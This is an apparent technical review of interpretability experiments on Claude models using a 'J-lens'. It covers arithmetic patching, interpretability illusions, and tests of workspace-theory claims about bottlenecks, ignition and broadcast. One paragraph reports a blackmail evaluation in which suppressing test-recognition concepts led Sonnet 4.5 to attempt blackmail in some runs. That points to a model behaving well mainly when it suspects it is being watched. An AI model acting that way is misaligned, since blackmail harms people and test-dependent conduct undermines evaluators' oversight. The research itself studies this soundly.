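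The clearest example is arithmetic. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", whose three steps give 21, 42 and 49. In the lens readouts, 21 reached first place about 71% of the way up the model, 42 roughly eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the last few layers. To test whether the model uses the numbers in that order, the researchers patched them without using the lens. They averaged activations over many prompts in which the first sum was 21, did the same for another value, and added the difference between the averages at one layer at a time. Patching the first sum changed the answer only at around 71% of the way up. Patching the product changed it at around 79%, and patching the final value worked only in the last few layers.

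They then swapped J-lens vectors in Sonnet 4.5. Replacing 42 with 63 raised the probability of 70, which is $63 + 7$. Replacing 21 with 63 raised the probability of 133, which is $63 \times 2 + 7$. A vector that only made the model inclined to say "63" would not have produced these answers or had different effects depending on which number it replaced. Replacing an active direction for "doubled" with "tripled" also changed the answer to 70, which is $21 \times 3 + 7$. However, swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space.

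A direction can even have the opposite of its guaranteed effect. In one test, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower implied France without naming it, and the model was told to name either the country described or a different one. Across 63 items of this kind, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the implied concept's J-lens vector in layers between 38% and 54% of the way up the model. The model could still name the concept when asked to, but when told to avoid it, it failed about five times as often as it did without the ablation. An equally large ablation of another concept from the same category had a significantly smaller effect. If the vector only promoted the word "France", removing it would have made "France" less likely under both instructions. Ablating it in later layers, between 75% and 92%, did have that effect.

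### Patches that create the effect they measure

An intervention can change the output in exactly the expected way and still misidentify what the model uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this for subspace patching, which copies one part of an activation from a run on a different input. Their toy network takes a number $x$, turns it into three hidden numbers, and gives twice the second plus the third as its output:

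$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The first hidden number varies with the input, but no later computation uses it, so it is causally disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the signal from the input to the output.

The network produces $h = (1,0,1)$ on $x = 1$ and $h = (5,0,5)$ on $x = 5$. We can patch the component along the direction $(1,1,0)$ from the second run into the first. Between the runs, the first number, which is disconnected from the output, differs by 4, and the second, which is dormant, doesn't differ. The patch divides this difference equally between the two numbers, which activates the dormant one and gives $(3,2,1)$. The output is then $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, just as if the patch had replaced the stored value of $x$, although the network never uses this direction to carry $x$.

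Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that mentions Mary and John and breaks off as John hands someone a bottle of milk, the model supplies "Mary". To do this, it tracks whether the repeated name, John, came first or second. Earlier research had found that the MLP block in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to this. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as desired. They found a direction in that block that seemed to encode the position. Patching it from a sentence with the names in the other order reduced the correct name's lead in score by 46.7%, but patching the block's entire activation increased the lead by 8%.

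They also tested the direction itself. The block has 3,072 neurons but writes into a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on the output. If the rest of the direction carried the signal, removing the part in those dimensions should have made no difference, but the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The effect of a direction they trained in the residual stream fell much less, from 140.7% to 127.5%, and they consider residual-stream patches less prone to the problem.

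They also connect the illusion to fact editing. A small change to a model's weights can make it state a new fact even when those weights did not store the old one, because the edit can activate a dormant pathway. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model stored the original fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the toy network are artificial, because rotating its coordinates can make the illusory direction the one that carries the signal. But they reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the activations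 of different components. In the GPT-2 case, one direction has a large effect in a block whose full activation has no such effect, which is a reason to look for another explanation whether or not we call this an illusion.

J-lens swaps are less exposed to this illusion because they take place in the residual stream and use vectors that, by definition, have an average effect on the output. Nobody trained these vectors to succeed on a particular task, and the amounts that a swap moves come from the activation itself.

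### Activations the model never produces

A J-lens swap still creates an activation that the model would be unlikely to produce on its own. On a real prompt about ants, both the J-space component and the rest of the activation would represent an ant. After a swap from spider to ant, the J-space component represents an ant, but most of the rest still represents a spider. The later layers were not trained on this combination, so their response may not reflect how they normally work. The arithmetic patches are safer in this respect because they add the difference between two averages of real activations.

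Nanda expects noise in the J-lens to matter more for interventions than for readouts. An ablation removes only the part of a concept that lies along the estimated direction. A researcher can compensate by steering strongly against that direction, but this also amplifies the error in the estimate.

Nanda's team encountered this problem in Qwen 3.6 27B. On ambiguous sentences, the readout contained Chinese tokens that mean roughly "what does this mean". Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally recognised a pun, but when the team steered against those tokens, it explained the nutritional benefits of eggs. Ablating the tokens had little effect. The team steered as strongly as they could while keeping the model coherent, and this reduced how often it recognised the kind of text it was reading in their test prompts. Nanda takes this as decent evidence that the tokens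 play a causal role, but warns that it is always hard to rule out that steering is just breaking the model.

Long outputs add another complication, because a model reads its own words as it writes. In the blackmail scenario, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words. The share of runs in which Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180. They conclude that recognizing the test had helped restrain the model.

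Nanda's more mundane explanation is that the ablation may mainly stop the model from writing words like "test". If the model hasn't written that it is being tested, it will continue differently. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unmodified model did not attempt blackmail even in runs where it wrote nothing about a test. Experiments that measure a single next word, like the spider swap, avoid this problem.

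### When a part does more than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows why it is a mistake to treat a larger effect as stronger evidence of having found the right direction, as researchers often do. Suppose that an output is $z = 3a - 2b$, and that replacing one input with another raises both $a$ and $b$ by 1. Patching the whole state changes the output by $3 - 2 = 1$, while patching $a$ alone changes it by 3. The second effect is larger because $b$ stays fixed and no longer offsets part of the change from $a$, so the larger effect doesn't show that $a$ isolates the relevant concept.

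They prove that, to first order, the effects of parts at right angles to one another always add up to the effect of the whole. If $P$ picks out one part of the difference $\Delta$ between two states and $w$ is the gradient of the output, then

$$w \cdot \Delta = w \cdot P\Delta + w \cdot (I - P)\Delta$$

Patching part of a model's state can have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if patching the rest has an opposing effect. A training objective that rewards larger effects favors such parts. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts, distributed alignment search scores a median of two to three times as high as patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched a single learned direction in the final state of a small Qwen model reading a film review. This shifted the model's preference between "terrible" and "great" about three times as far as replacing the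 entire review did. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, to match the effect of patching the whole state.

The direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful shows the same pattern. Patching it removed 140.7% of the correct name's lead, while patching the whole residual stream at that point removed 123.6%.

J-lens vectors come from average gradients rather than from training on the outcome of a patch, so they are not subject to the particular bias that Tanyel and Ayvaz describe. But Tanyel and Ayvaz's result is a reason not to rank lenses by the size of their effects alone. It also suggests comparing J-lens swaps with a patch that transplants the whole activation from a prompt about ants into the one about spiders. The network itself produces the effect of that patch, so the comparison would show whether a swap transmits part of this effect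 or adds something else.

### Effects that go missing

Interventions can also fail to reveal content that the model does use. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues, who found that ablating one component of a language model can activate backup components further on. In the simplest case, one component writes a value $a$ and a later one adds whatever is missing, $1 - a$. The total is

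$$a + (1 - a) = 1$$

with or without the first component, so ablating it changes nothing, even though it normally supplies the whole value.

This kind of repair can happen at many points in the residual stream. If a researcher ablates "China" at one layer, the next layer may recompute it from information elsewhere in the activation. A similar process probably explains the 28% of two-hop trials in which the remainder redirected the answer, since most of these redirections disappeared under clamping. Gurnee and colleagues therefore usually apply a swap at every token position and over a range of layers, which leaves fewer places for the original concept to return. When an ablation has no effect, it is still hard to tell whether the model never used the content or compensated for its removal, and this uncertainty applies to any claim that a task bypasses the J-space.

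### How freely one may map an algorithm onto a network

Some researchers go beyond single concepts and claim that a network implements a whole algorithm, such as "identify the animal, then look up its number of legs". Causal abstraction is a framework for testing such claims. The researcher maps the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's activations, changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether the outputs match. The share of cases in which they match is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

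The test depends on how complicated the map is allowed to be. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that a map of unlimited complexity can match almost any algorithm to almost any network, because an activation usually still contains enough information to identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can recover that input, run the algorithm with the changed variable, and produce an activation that makes the network give the required output. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performed. Simple maps do not entirely remove this problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite an observation by Sutter and colleagues that even a linear map can score higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map has partly learned the task.

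The J-lens leaves researchers much less freedom, because it uses the same matrices for tasks involving spiders, sums and rhymes, and the vocabulary determines which direction stands for which word. They still choose the layers, the strength of the swap and sometimes a group of related tokens. Each of these choices could make success more likely if they made it after seeing the results.

Even a successful swap does not show which algorithm the model uses. The model might go directly from the animal to its number of legs, or it might first classify the animal as an arachnid or an insect and then retrieve that group's number of legs. Swapping "spider" for "ant" gives 6 either way. To distinguish the two algorithms, a researcher would have to leave "spider" unchanged and change only the classification.

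## What would count as a bottleneck

Swapping "spider" for "ant" shows that a model uses the animal to work out the number of legs. It doesn't show that "spider" had to compete for a place, or that the model had no other way to reach the answer. The bottleneck in workspace theory involves both competition and the lack of another route, and transformers have several limits that only partly resemble it.

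### Four kinds of limit

One of them is sparseness. A sparse code describes each situation with a few items from a large set, as the J-space does with about 25 of its many thousands of vectors. But the number of active items may depend on the situation rather than on how many the store can hold. A control panel with a thousand warning lights usually shows two or three because few things go wrong at once, but all thousand could light up.

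A single attention head is also a narrow channel. It compresses what it reads to $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers, often 64 or 128, before writing the result back, so its combined matrix can transmit at most that many independent directions:

$$\text{rank}(W_O W_V) \le d_{\text{head}}$$

Each attention head in GPT-3 passes on 128 numbers from a vector of 12,288. But each layer has 96 heads, which together have room for the whole vector (96 × 128 = 12,288), so one head can carry information that another drops.

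Within each head, positions compete for weight. The softmax function makes the weights add up to one:

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} = 1$$

An attention head that gives more weight to "webs" must give less to "legs". But words compete for weight separately in each head and at each position, so a word that gets no weight from one head can get nearly all of another's.

In workspace theory, a bottleneck is a shared stage that information must pass through. According to *A Case for AI Consciousness*, representations from different modules compete to enter the workspace, and the outcome depends on activity in the modules (bottom-up attention) and on what the workspace already holds (top-down attention). Representations that lose remain unavailable to every process that depends on the workspace.

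This is why a transformer's "attention" is not by itself selective attention. When a person attends to one conversation at a party, the others become largely unavailable for report, memory and deliberate action, all at the same time. A transformer's attention copies information between positions, and copying from one position erases nothing at the others. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the model can retrieve any earlier representation without loss, as long as a lower layer computed it, while human working memory fades within seconds. Many attention heads could still learn to favour the same content, which would amount to selection. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that something like this happens, because the question a model has to answer affects what enters the J-space, but they have not identified the mechanism.

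*Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) suggests that a high-capacity AI system could make large amounts of information available to many subsystems without any special workspace. So finding that many processes have access to the same information is not evidence that it passed through a bottleneck.

### Is the residual stream the bottleneck?

The residual stream is an obvious candidate because layers can pass results to one another only through it. Butlin, Long and colleagues set out the case for it in a 2023 assessment of AI systems against theories of consciousness. The stream has fewer dimensions than the layers that read from it and write to it. Attention heads in later layers can use its contents to influence processing at any later position, which resembles global broadcast. Each layer's output also depends on what the stream already contains, which resembles state-dependent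 selection.

Butlin, Long and colleagues then doubted that the stream restricts anything, because it is as wide as the model's input at each position. Their more basic objection is that a transformer has no recurrence. If each module belongs to a particular layer, it can send information up the stream but never receive any from higher layers, so the broadcast is not global. If modules extend over many layers, nothing separates them from the stream. They concluded that there was only a relatively weak case that transformer language models had any of the properties they derived from workspace theory.

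The J-space has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Information has to pass through the residual stream, but the stream may not be narrow. The J-space is narrow, but information may not have to pass through it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, treats the J-space results as a partial answer to the worry that transformers have no competition over a limited-capacity bottleneck. That conclusion needs four premises:

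1. Only a few concepts can be decoded from an activation at once.
2. The decoder captures the store that the relevant processes use.
3. Content in the store excludes competing content.
4. The relevant processes have no other route to the excluded content.

### How many concepts fit?

Gurnee and colleagues arrived at 25 by rebuilding activations from J-lens vectors, adding one vector at a time. Let $E(K)$ be the share of an activation that the best $K$ vectors reproduce. Each new vector adds $E(K) - E(K-1)$, and they stopped counting when this gain fell below the gain from an equally large set of random directions. This count was near zero in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers and levelled off at a median of about 25 in the workspace band.

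This measures occupancy, which is not the same as capacity. A lift that usually carries six people may have room for twenty. Finding its capacity requires adding people until no more fit.

Another experiment comes closer to doing this. Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 comma-separated words. Pooled over the workspace layers, the top 25 contained about six unrelated words. This count did not rise as the list went on, because all but the most recent few words dropped out. At a single layer, the count was only one or two.

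Lists of related words gave a different result. After the single word "shark", the readout already contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Within the first few items of a list drawn from one category, it contained nearly all 80 words, including those the model had not read yet. The model could not have been remembering those unread words, so Gurnee and colleagues conclude that it was representing the category, which shows up in the readout as the many words that belong to it. A top-25 list also holds only 25 words, so a count close to 80 must combine words from different layers.

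The figure of 25 can therefore be higher than the number of ideas. If a model is thinking of the sea and of danger, and each idea activates a dozen related words, the procedure counts 24 vectors for two ideas. Dehaene and Naccache note that human working memory is typically estimated to hold three or four items, and suggest that the J-space's contents may be best understood as a single "state of mind" instead of dozens of separate ones.

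The count can also be too low. A concept with no one-token name may add only a fragment to the count, or nothing. The procedure also ignores content too weak to beat random directions, and it doesn't measure ideas stored outside the J-space, where more than 90% of the variance lies. These errors don't cancel predictably, since redundancy depends on the topic and missing concepts depend on the vocabulary. So the experiments support the first premise, that the lens shows few unrelated concepts at once, better than they support any particular number. The second premise remains uncertain, because the missing concepts may be in the same store.

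The pooled count of six may overstate how much the model holds at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model increases its effective capacity by keeping different concepts in different layers. But the layers work one after another, so a word that appears only 50% of the way up and another that appears only at 80% may never be available to the same component. In that case, the model would be handling one or two words at a time in quick succession.

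### Does one content exclude another?

To show competition, the arrival of one content has to make another leave or keep it out. Occupancy alone doesn't show this. In one list of eight animals followed by eight colours, the readout consisted mostly of colour words after the first colour. Gurnee and colleagues then used lists of four 20-word blocks, with a different category for each block. Each category appeared at the start of its block, stayed throughout and disappeared within a few words of the next block. Since words persisted for as long as their category continued, the passage of text alone did not remove them.

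A full store would behave this way, but so would a store with spare room that holds only what is relevant. After "red, blue", another colour is a more likely continuation than an animal, and the J-lens is designed to find words that the model is inclined to produce now or later. Even a model with unlimited capacity would not need to keep animals ready. A list task that required the model to keep both categories ready for a later question would separate the two explanations.

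In another experiment, suggested by Dehaene and Naccache, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model two tasks at once. When people do two demanding tasks together, the tasks interfere, and the second is often delayed by hundreds of milliseconds. While copying a fixed sentence, the model had to concentrate either on two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or on one concept and the sum $3^2 - 2$. The researchers took the tokens where one task's content was in the top ten and measured how often the other task's content was also in the top ten. They compared this with how often that other content appeared at the same tokens in a separate prompt that contained only its task.

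| What the model held in mind | Both present at the same token | Comparison from separate prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and the answer to a sum | 0.09 | 0.29 |

The two concepts hardly affected each other, but the concept and the computed answer seldom appeared together. For instance, while the model copied the word "crookedly", fruit words appeared at "ook", and the answer to the sum appeared later, at "on". Overall, the answer appeared moderately less often when the model also had to hold a concept in mind. It reached the top five somewhere in the response on 72% of those trials, compared with 95% when the sum was the only task.

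A store with a fixed number of slots would not produce this difference, since two concepts should also compete for slots. The results fit better with a limit on computation. Working out a sum may need much of the J-space for several layers, while holding a concept needs little. The model can use different tokens for different tasks, so it could still do both over the course of a sentence despite a limit at each token.

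Ranked lists can also create the appearance of competition. Suppose that "orange" has a score of 5 and is in the top ten. If ten words about arithmetic enter with scores of 6, "orange" drops out of the list although its own score hasn't changed. The same problem affects the word lists, where the cut-off was the top 25. This effect cannot be the whole explanation, because the two concepts shared the top ten at nearly the expected rate. But a sum brings its own words, such as "nine", "seven", "answer" and "equals", which may fill more of the list than a second concept does. Comparing the scores with and without the sum would show whether the fruit concept had actually weakened.

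### Is there another route?

Even if the J-space is full and excludes competing content, it is a bottleneck only for processes that cannot get that content elsewhere. When an animal drops out of the readout at a comma, the model's representation of it remains at the position where the animal appeared in the list. Later attention heads can read the full residual stream at that position, including the parts outside the J-space. A person recalling a list from memory cannot look back at a forgotten word in this way.

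He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, avoided this problem by building a small language model in which a workspace is the only connection between modules, so the fourth premise is true by design. One module stores who holds each object, and another stores where each person is. Answering "Where is the football?" requires passing information between them. With the workspace switched off, accuracy on such questions fell by 69 to 78 percentage points, while accuracy on questions that needed only one module fell by at most 2.3 points. He and Wu also proved that with the workspace off, the answering module's output can depend only on the question and that module's own memory.

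They then trained a version with a second connection between the modules. Switching off the workspace now did so little damage that it seemed almost unnecessary. But when they replaced a message in the workspace with one from a different story, such as one in which Bill and not Jeff has the football, the effect on the answer showed that the model was still using the workspace. So a model can use a workspace that isn't a bottleneck, and an ablation can fail to detect that use. When an ablation does cause damage, it shows that information was flowing through the channel, but not that the model could never have learned or used another one.

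He and Wu note that interventions on a large pretrained model leave other pathways open. For Claude, the best evidence for the fourth premise is the clamping experiment on two-hop questions. Changing the concept outside the J-space rarely redirected the answer, although clamping can make the other routes look weaker than they are. In the arithmetic example, however, the model seems to have done its first addition outside the J-space. Since the wiring always provides other routes, any bottleneck in Claude must be learned, and researchers have to establish it separately for each kind of process.

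### Ambiguous countries and ignition

Workspace theory also predicts how content enters the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache hold that content there can vary in intensity, but that it is either present or absent, depending on whether the workspace is free or already occupied. They proposed showing a model a stimulus at different strengths, such as an image at increasing contrast. If there is ignition, the J-space should switch on at a threshold, while the response in earlier layers rises steadily. At the threshold, the J-space should respond fully on some runs and hardly at all on others.

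Gurnee and colleagues ran a related experiment. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, and replaced the country's initial vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors:

$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

They raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. At every layer, they measured how far the activation $h(\alpha)$ had moved along the line from pure B to pure A:

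$$s(\alpha) = \frac{(h(\alpha)-h(0))\cdot(h(1)-h(0))}{\lVert h(1)-h(0)\rVert^2}$$

This share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A, and is calculated without the J-lens. In the early layers, it rose roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. From about 38% of the way up the layers, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them as $\alpha$ changed, so the model was treating the mixture as one country or the other.

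The change developed over several layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured the increase in $\alpha$ needed to take the share from 10% to 90%, which would be 0.8 for a proportional response. This increase fell steeply between about 21% and 42% of the way up, and was somewhat smaller in the J-space than outside it. For the most ambiguous mixture of each pair, the shares in early layers were mostly close to 0.5. About halfway up, most of those in the J-space were near 0 or 1, while many of those outside it were still near 0.5. Further up, both parts had largely settled on one country.

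*From cacophony to hierarchy* describes the transitions as ignition-like and all-or-none. Dehaene and Naccache's first draft listed ignition as not yet fully demonstrated, but they later added that the J-space quickly becomes an all-or-none representation of one possibility. However, they had asked whether a weak stimulus enters at all, while this experiment tests which of two countries wins. The input always contains a country, and the mixture never becomes too faint to detect. A sharp boundary between two categories is compatible with ignition, but it doesn't require a workspace.

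Stacking ordinary layers can be enough to create one. Suppose that each layer changes a share $x$ to

$$f(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3$$

This function leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 where they are and moves every other value between 0 and 1 slightly towards whichever of the two is nearer. An input of 0.4 becomes 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03 over five layers, while an input of 0.6 ends at 0.97. The two similar inputs end up far apart, although no layer makes a sudden jump and nothing competes for limited space.

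The two clusters at the most ambiguous mixture add no evidence beyond the sharp switch in each sentence. In human experiments, the same stimulus can produce either outcome on different trials. A transformer given the same input computes the same activations, so the variation here comes from differences between sentences. If one sentence switches countries at $\alpha = 0.48$ and another at 0.52, a mixture of 0.5 will put them on opposite sides. A sharp switch in each sentence is therefore enough to produce the two clusters.

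A closer test would vary the strength of one country's representation, for example by fading its vector towards the average vector of many words, then repeat the series while the model does mental arithmetic. If entry depends on free capacity, the threshold should be higher during the arithmetic. This would combine the ambiguous-country experiment with the one on two simultaneous tasks, which Gurnee and colleagues ran separately.

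### Sharp boundaries in other models

Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work as showing similar boundaries in middle-layer representations. In that work, *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) mainly blended the activations of two prompts after the first layer, rather than a middle one, and measured the effect on the last layer's output. For unlike prompts, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. For similar prompts, such as two that differed only in ending with "mist" or "dust", it changed almost steadily. Blending after the seventh layer of one model instead produced a smoother but still substantial jump.

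Randomly initialised models responded almost linearly, and the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models, though Gemma was an exception. The method does not show at which layer the model settles on one alternative. The sharp jumps also occurred for two prompts ending in "was very" and "was in", which the model would continue with "quiet" and "a". Choosing the right kind of word to follow "very" is the sort of routine processing that workspace theory places outside the workspace, so trained transformers seem to draw sharp distinctions quite generally.

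Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, tried to measure ignition with a single number. Rahbar trained probes at every layer of 12 models, mostly for grammatical properties, and fitted an S-shaped curve to their accuracy:

$$f(\ell) = y_{\min} + \frac{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}{1+e^{-\beta(\ell-\ell_0)}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $y_{\min}$ and $y_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest accuracy, and $\ell_0$ is the midpoint of the rise. The index is the steepness $\beta$, which averaged 130.0 for standard transformers and 68.7 for two versions of Mamba, a model that uses a running state instead of attention to carry information along the text. Shuffling the labels reduced the average across 11 of the models from 113.1 to 11.8, so the index reflects more than the probes' ability to memorise.

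But the curve in workspace theory has stimulus strength on its horizontal axis, and Rahbar's has layer depth. If layer 10 writes a signal of strength $s$ into the residual stream, where there was no signal before, the signal appears in a single step as a function of depth but increases in proportion to $s$. A model could therefore have the highest possible index without any threshold.

Rahbar varied the strength of the input by masking some of its tokens, and predicted that stronger inputs would give steeper curves. This did not hold consistently, and several models had their steepest curves when most of the input was masked. Three of the paper's four advance predictions failed as stated. A steepness ($\beta$) of 130 is also hard to interpret. By the paper's formula, the curve rises from 10% to 90% in $4.39/\beta$ layers, which is about a thirtieth of a layer. Even if depth is measured from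 0 to 1 across the whole model, the rise takes about 3% of the depth, less than one layer in a 24-layer model. Probes that sample whole layers cannot measure a transition that narrow, and 23% of the fits reached the maximum $\beta$ of 300 that Rahbar had set.

Leaving out those fits widened the relative gap, to 77.2 for the transformers against 36.4 for Mamba. This supports a difference in how abruptly grammatical information becomes decodable. Rahbar attributes the difference to attention, which could broadcast information globally, but Mamba also differs from the transformers in other ways. The probes also cannot show whether either kind of model uses the information detected, let alone whether that information had to pass through a limited store.

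## What would count as broadcast

Later layers of a transformer can read whatever an earlier layer writes, so in one sense the model broadcasts everything it computes. Since this is also true of an untrained network, broadcast in a workspace has to mean something more.

### Available, widely read and used in common

Content is *available* if later components could take it as input. The wiring makes anything in the residual stream available until a later layer cancels it. Content is *widely read* if many components respond to it, and *used in common* if many different operations use it to represent the same thing. For example, the component that looks up capitals and the one that looks up languages might both use a certain vector to represent France.

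Many components can read a representation without using the information in it. For example, the part of the residual stream that represents France adds to the vector's length, which changes the number that normalisation divides the vector by. Every component therefore responds very slightly to that part, even one that only closes brackets.

A word that stays in the readout for many layers shows only that the content is available, which isn't enough to establish broadcast. Suppose layer 30 of a 60-layer model writes the unembedding's direction for "spider" into the residual stream, and no later layer responds to it or alters it. The lens will show "spider" at every layer from 30 upwards, although only the unembedding uses it. Persistence from one token to the next requires slightly more, because the model must copy the word or compute it again. In Sonnet 4.5's workspace layers, the top token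 recurs at nearby positions more often than expected by chance, but a single attention head could do that copying.

### One country, four functions

The France-to-China swap, which changed the capital, language and continent together, comes from a larger experiment that tests for common use. Gurnee and colleagues chose four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four members and four functions in each. A function is a prompt to be completed with a fact about the member, such as "the capital of France is". Swapping each member for each of the other three gives 12 swaps per function, or 192 across the 16 functions. For a given swap, the edit to the activations is the same for all four functions.

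The expected answer became the model's first choice in 76 of the 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the size of the change raised this to 101, or 53%. Success varied widely by category. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number swaps did. The other 34 successes were mostly month swaps, since animal swaps rarely succeeded.

The experiment also tested each vector with only four of the sixteen functions, those in its own category. The results are good evidence that several operations use the same country vector, but they don't show that all sixteen functions use the same content.

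When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, but the expected answer often ranked higher than before. Success depended on how strongly the original concept was present, which Gurnee and colleagues measured as the cosine between the activation and the concept's J-lens vector. Countries had the highest cosines and number words the lowest.

Some of this relationship follows from how a swap works, because exchanging two coordinates changes little when the original concept is only slightly stronger than its replacement. A fixed-size change, applied regardless of the original concept's strength, would show how much of the relationship remains without this effect.

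Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the number words. The model may compute with small integers outside the workspace, or it may represent them in the workspace along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number tokens. Their arithmetic example gives some support to the first explanation. The swaps that worked in that example replaced computed values, so some number vectors do match a format that the model uses. Swaps of the 4 and the 17, which the prompt states outright, did almost nothing. Swapping the 7 made the corresponding answer much more probable, but not the most probable. The function prompts also state their number words outright, although number words are different tokens from digits.

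Researchers could help separate the explanations by building a vector for each number from average activations, without using the J-lens. If one such vector redirected all four functions, the model would have a common format for numbers that the J-lens misses. If each function needed its own vector, the model would have no common format.

In an invited commentary, Nanda explains why training might produce a common format. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball", "Chicago" and other facts at the word "Jordan", before later text shows which are relevant. Many later components might need "basketball", and many other players' names lead to it, so writing it in one standard direction is efficient. Nanda compares this to well-organised code, in which separate parts communicate through a fixed interface. But if only one circuit writes a concept and only one other reads it,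 the two may use a private direction. On this account, we should expect only some content to be in the common format.

### How strongly the next layer responds

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for broadcast in the model's weights. They took a direction $v$ of length 1, fed it by itself into the next layer's MLP block, and compared the size of the output with the typical output for random directions $u$:

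$$\text{gain}(v) = \frac{\lVert \text{MLP}_{\ell+1}(v)\rVert}{\text{median}_u\,\lVert \text{MLP}_{\ell+1}(u)\rVert}$$

The gain for J-lens vectors is close to 1 in the early layers, rises to about 10 in the workspace band, and falls again near the output. The gain stays near 1 in all layers for the directions that the previous layer's neurons write to.

A large response can come from only a few readers. One neuron that writes a vector of length 10 produces a total of the same length as 100 neurons that each write a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others, since $\sqrt{100} = 10$.

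The model also never receives one of these directions by itself. Suppose a neuron's output is $\max(0, x + y - 1)$, where $x$ represents France and $y$ represents a question about capitals. Given France alone, with $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, it outputs 0, but in a prompt that asks for the capital of France, $x$ and $y$ are both 1 and it outputs 1. Another neuron might respond to France alone but be inactive in every real sentence because something else always suppresses it. The gain can therefore be too low or too high, and Gurnee and colleagues call it a first-pass approximation.

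In a second analysis, the researchers sorted sparse-autoencoder features by how sharply each pointed at a few J-lens vectors, and took 2,000 features from each of six ranges. They then found the feature that best matched each neuron's input weights and counted the matches in each group. With no preference, each group would match about 17% of the neurons. In the early workspace layers, the group most aligned with the J-space matched up to 42%, and the least aligned matched 6%. The neurons' output weights showed the same preference, but it peaked in the late workspace layers. Many neurons thus seem set up to read J-space content soon after it appears, while more of the writing happens closer to the output.

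This is better evidence of wide reading than the gain, but it concerns the J-space as a whole rather than individual directions. If 40,000 neurons were split evenly among 2,000 directions, 20 neurons would read each direction, and they might perform 20 different operations or 20 parts of one.

### Attention heads that relay the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also searched for attention heads that relay J-lens vectors strongly and faithfully between positions in the text. They measured strength as the average length of $W_O W_V v$, the head's output for a J-lens vector $v$, relative to the average for random directions. They measured faithfulness by checking whether the output for "dog" resembled the "dog" vector more than the vectors for other words. A head that turned "dog" into "cat" and "cat" into "dog" could score well on strength but not on faithfulness. They also corrected for heads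 that copy everything.

They ranked the workspace layers' heads on both measures, scored each head by its worse rank, and called the top 1% "broadcast heads". They then repeated the search for five other sets of directions: a rotated copy of the J-lens vectors, three groups of autoencoder features, and the neurons' output directions. The heads selected for J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than those selected for any other set. Among the autoencoder features, those most aligned with the J-space had the heads that relayed them best.

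The researchers then switched off the broadcast heads at every position. For comparison, they switched off an equal number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Measure | Broadcast heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 readout tokens that remained, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the most likely next token changed | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting an injected concept, normally 0.54 | 0.09 | slightly above normal |

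About eight of the 25 tokens disappeared from the readout when the broadcast heads were off, compared with three or four for random heads. The other 17 remained, so the model must be computing much of the readout at the same position or relaying it through other heads. The effect on reports was much larger. In that test, something has to carry the concept from the user's message, where the researchers add it, to the model's answer. The broadcast heads evidently do much of the carrying, but reporting is only one operation. Repeating the 16-function experiment with these heads off would show whether other operations also depend on them.

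In measurements across all heads, J-space directions match the weights that determine what a head carries much better than other directions do. Their match with the weights that determine where a head attends is weaker. The score is the variance across heads, so it is high when some heads carry a direction strongly and others hardly carry it at all. A high score is therefore evidence of specialised relays, not of every head reading the same content.

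### Does the lens find influence because it selects for it?

Dehaene and Naccache take the weight measurements as a signature of global broadcasting. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues are less sure. They argue that the J-lens picks out vectors that affect the output, so we should expect those vectors to have large effects inside the model too, even if each works in a different way.

The mathematics supports this objection for the MLP gain. Let neuron $n$ read along the direction $i_n$, write along $o_n$, and have an average slope of $a_n$. If we ignore attention, normalisation and correlations between layers, a token's J-lens vector just before an MLP block is

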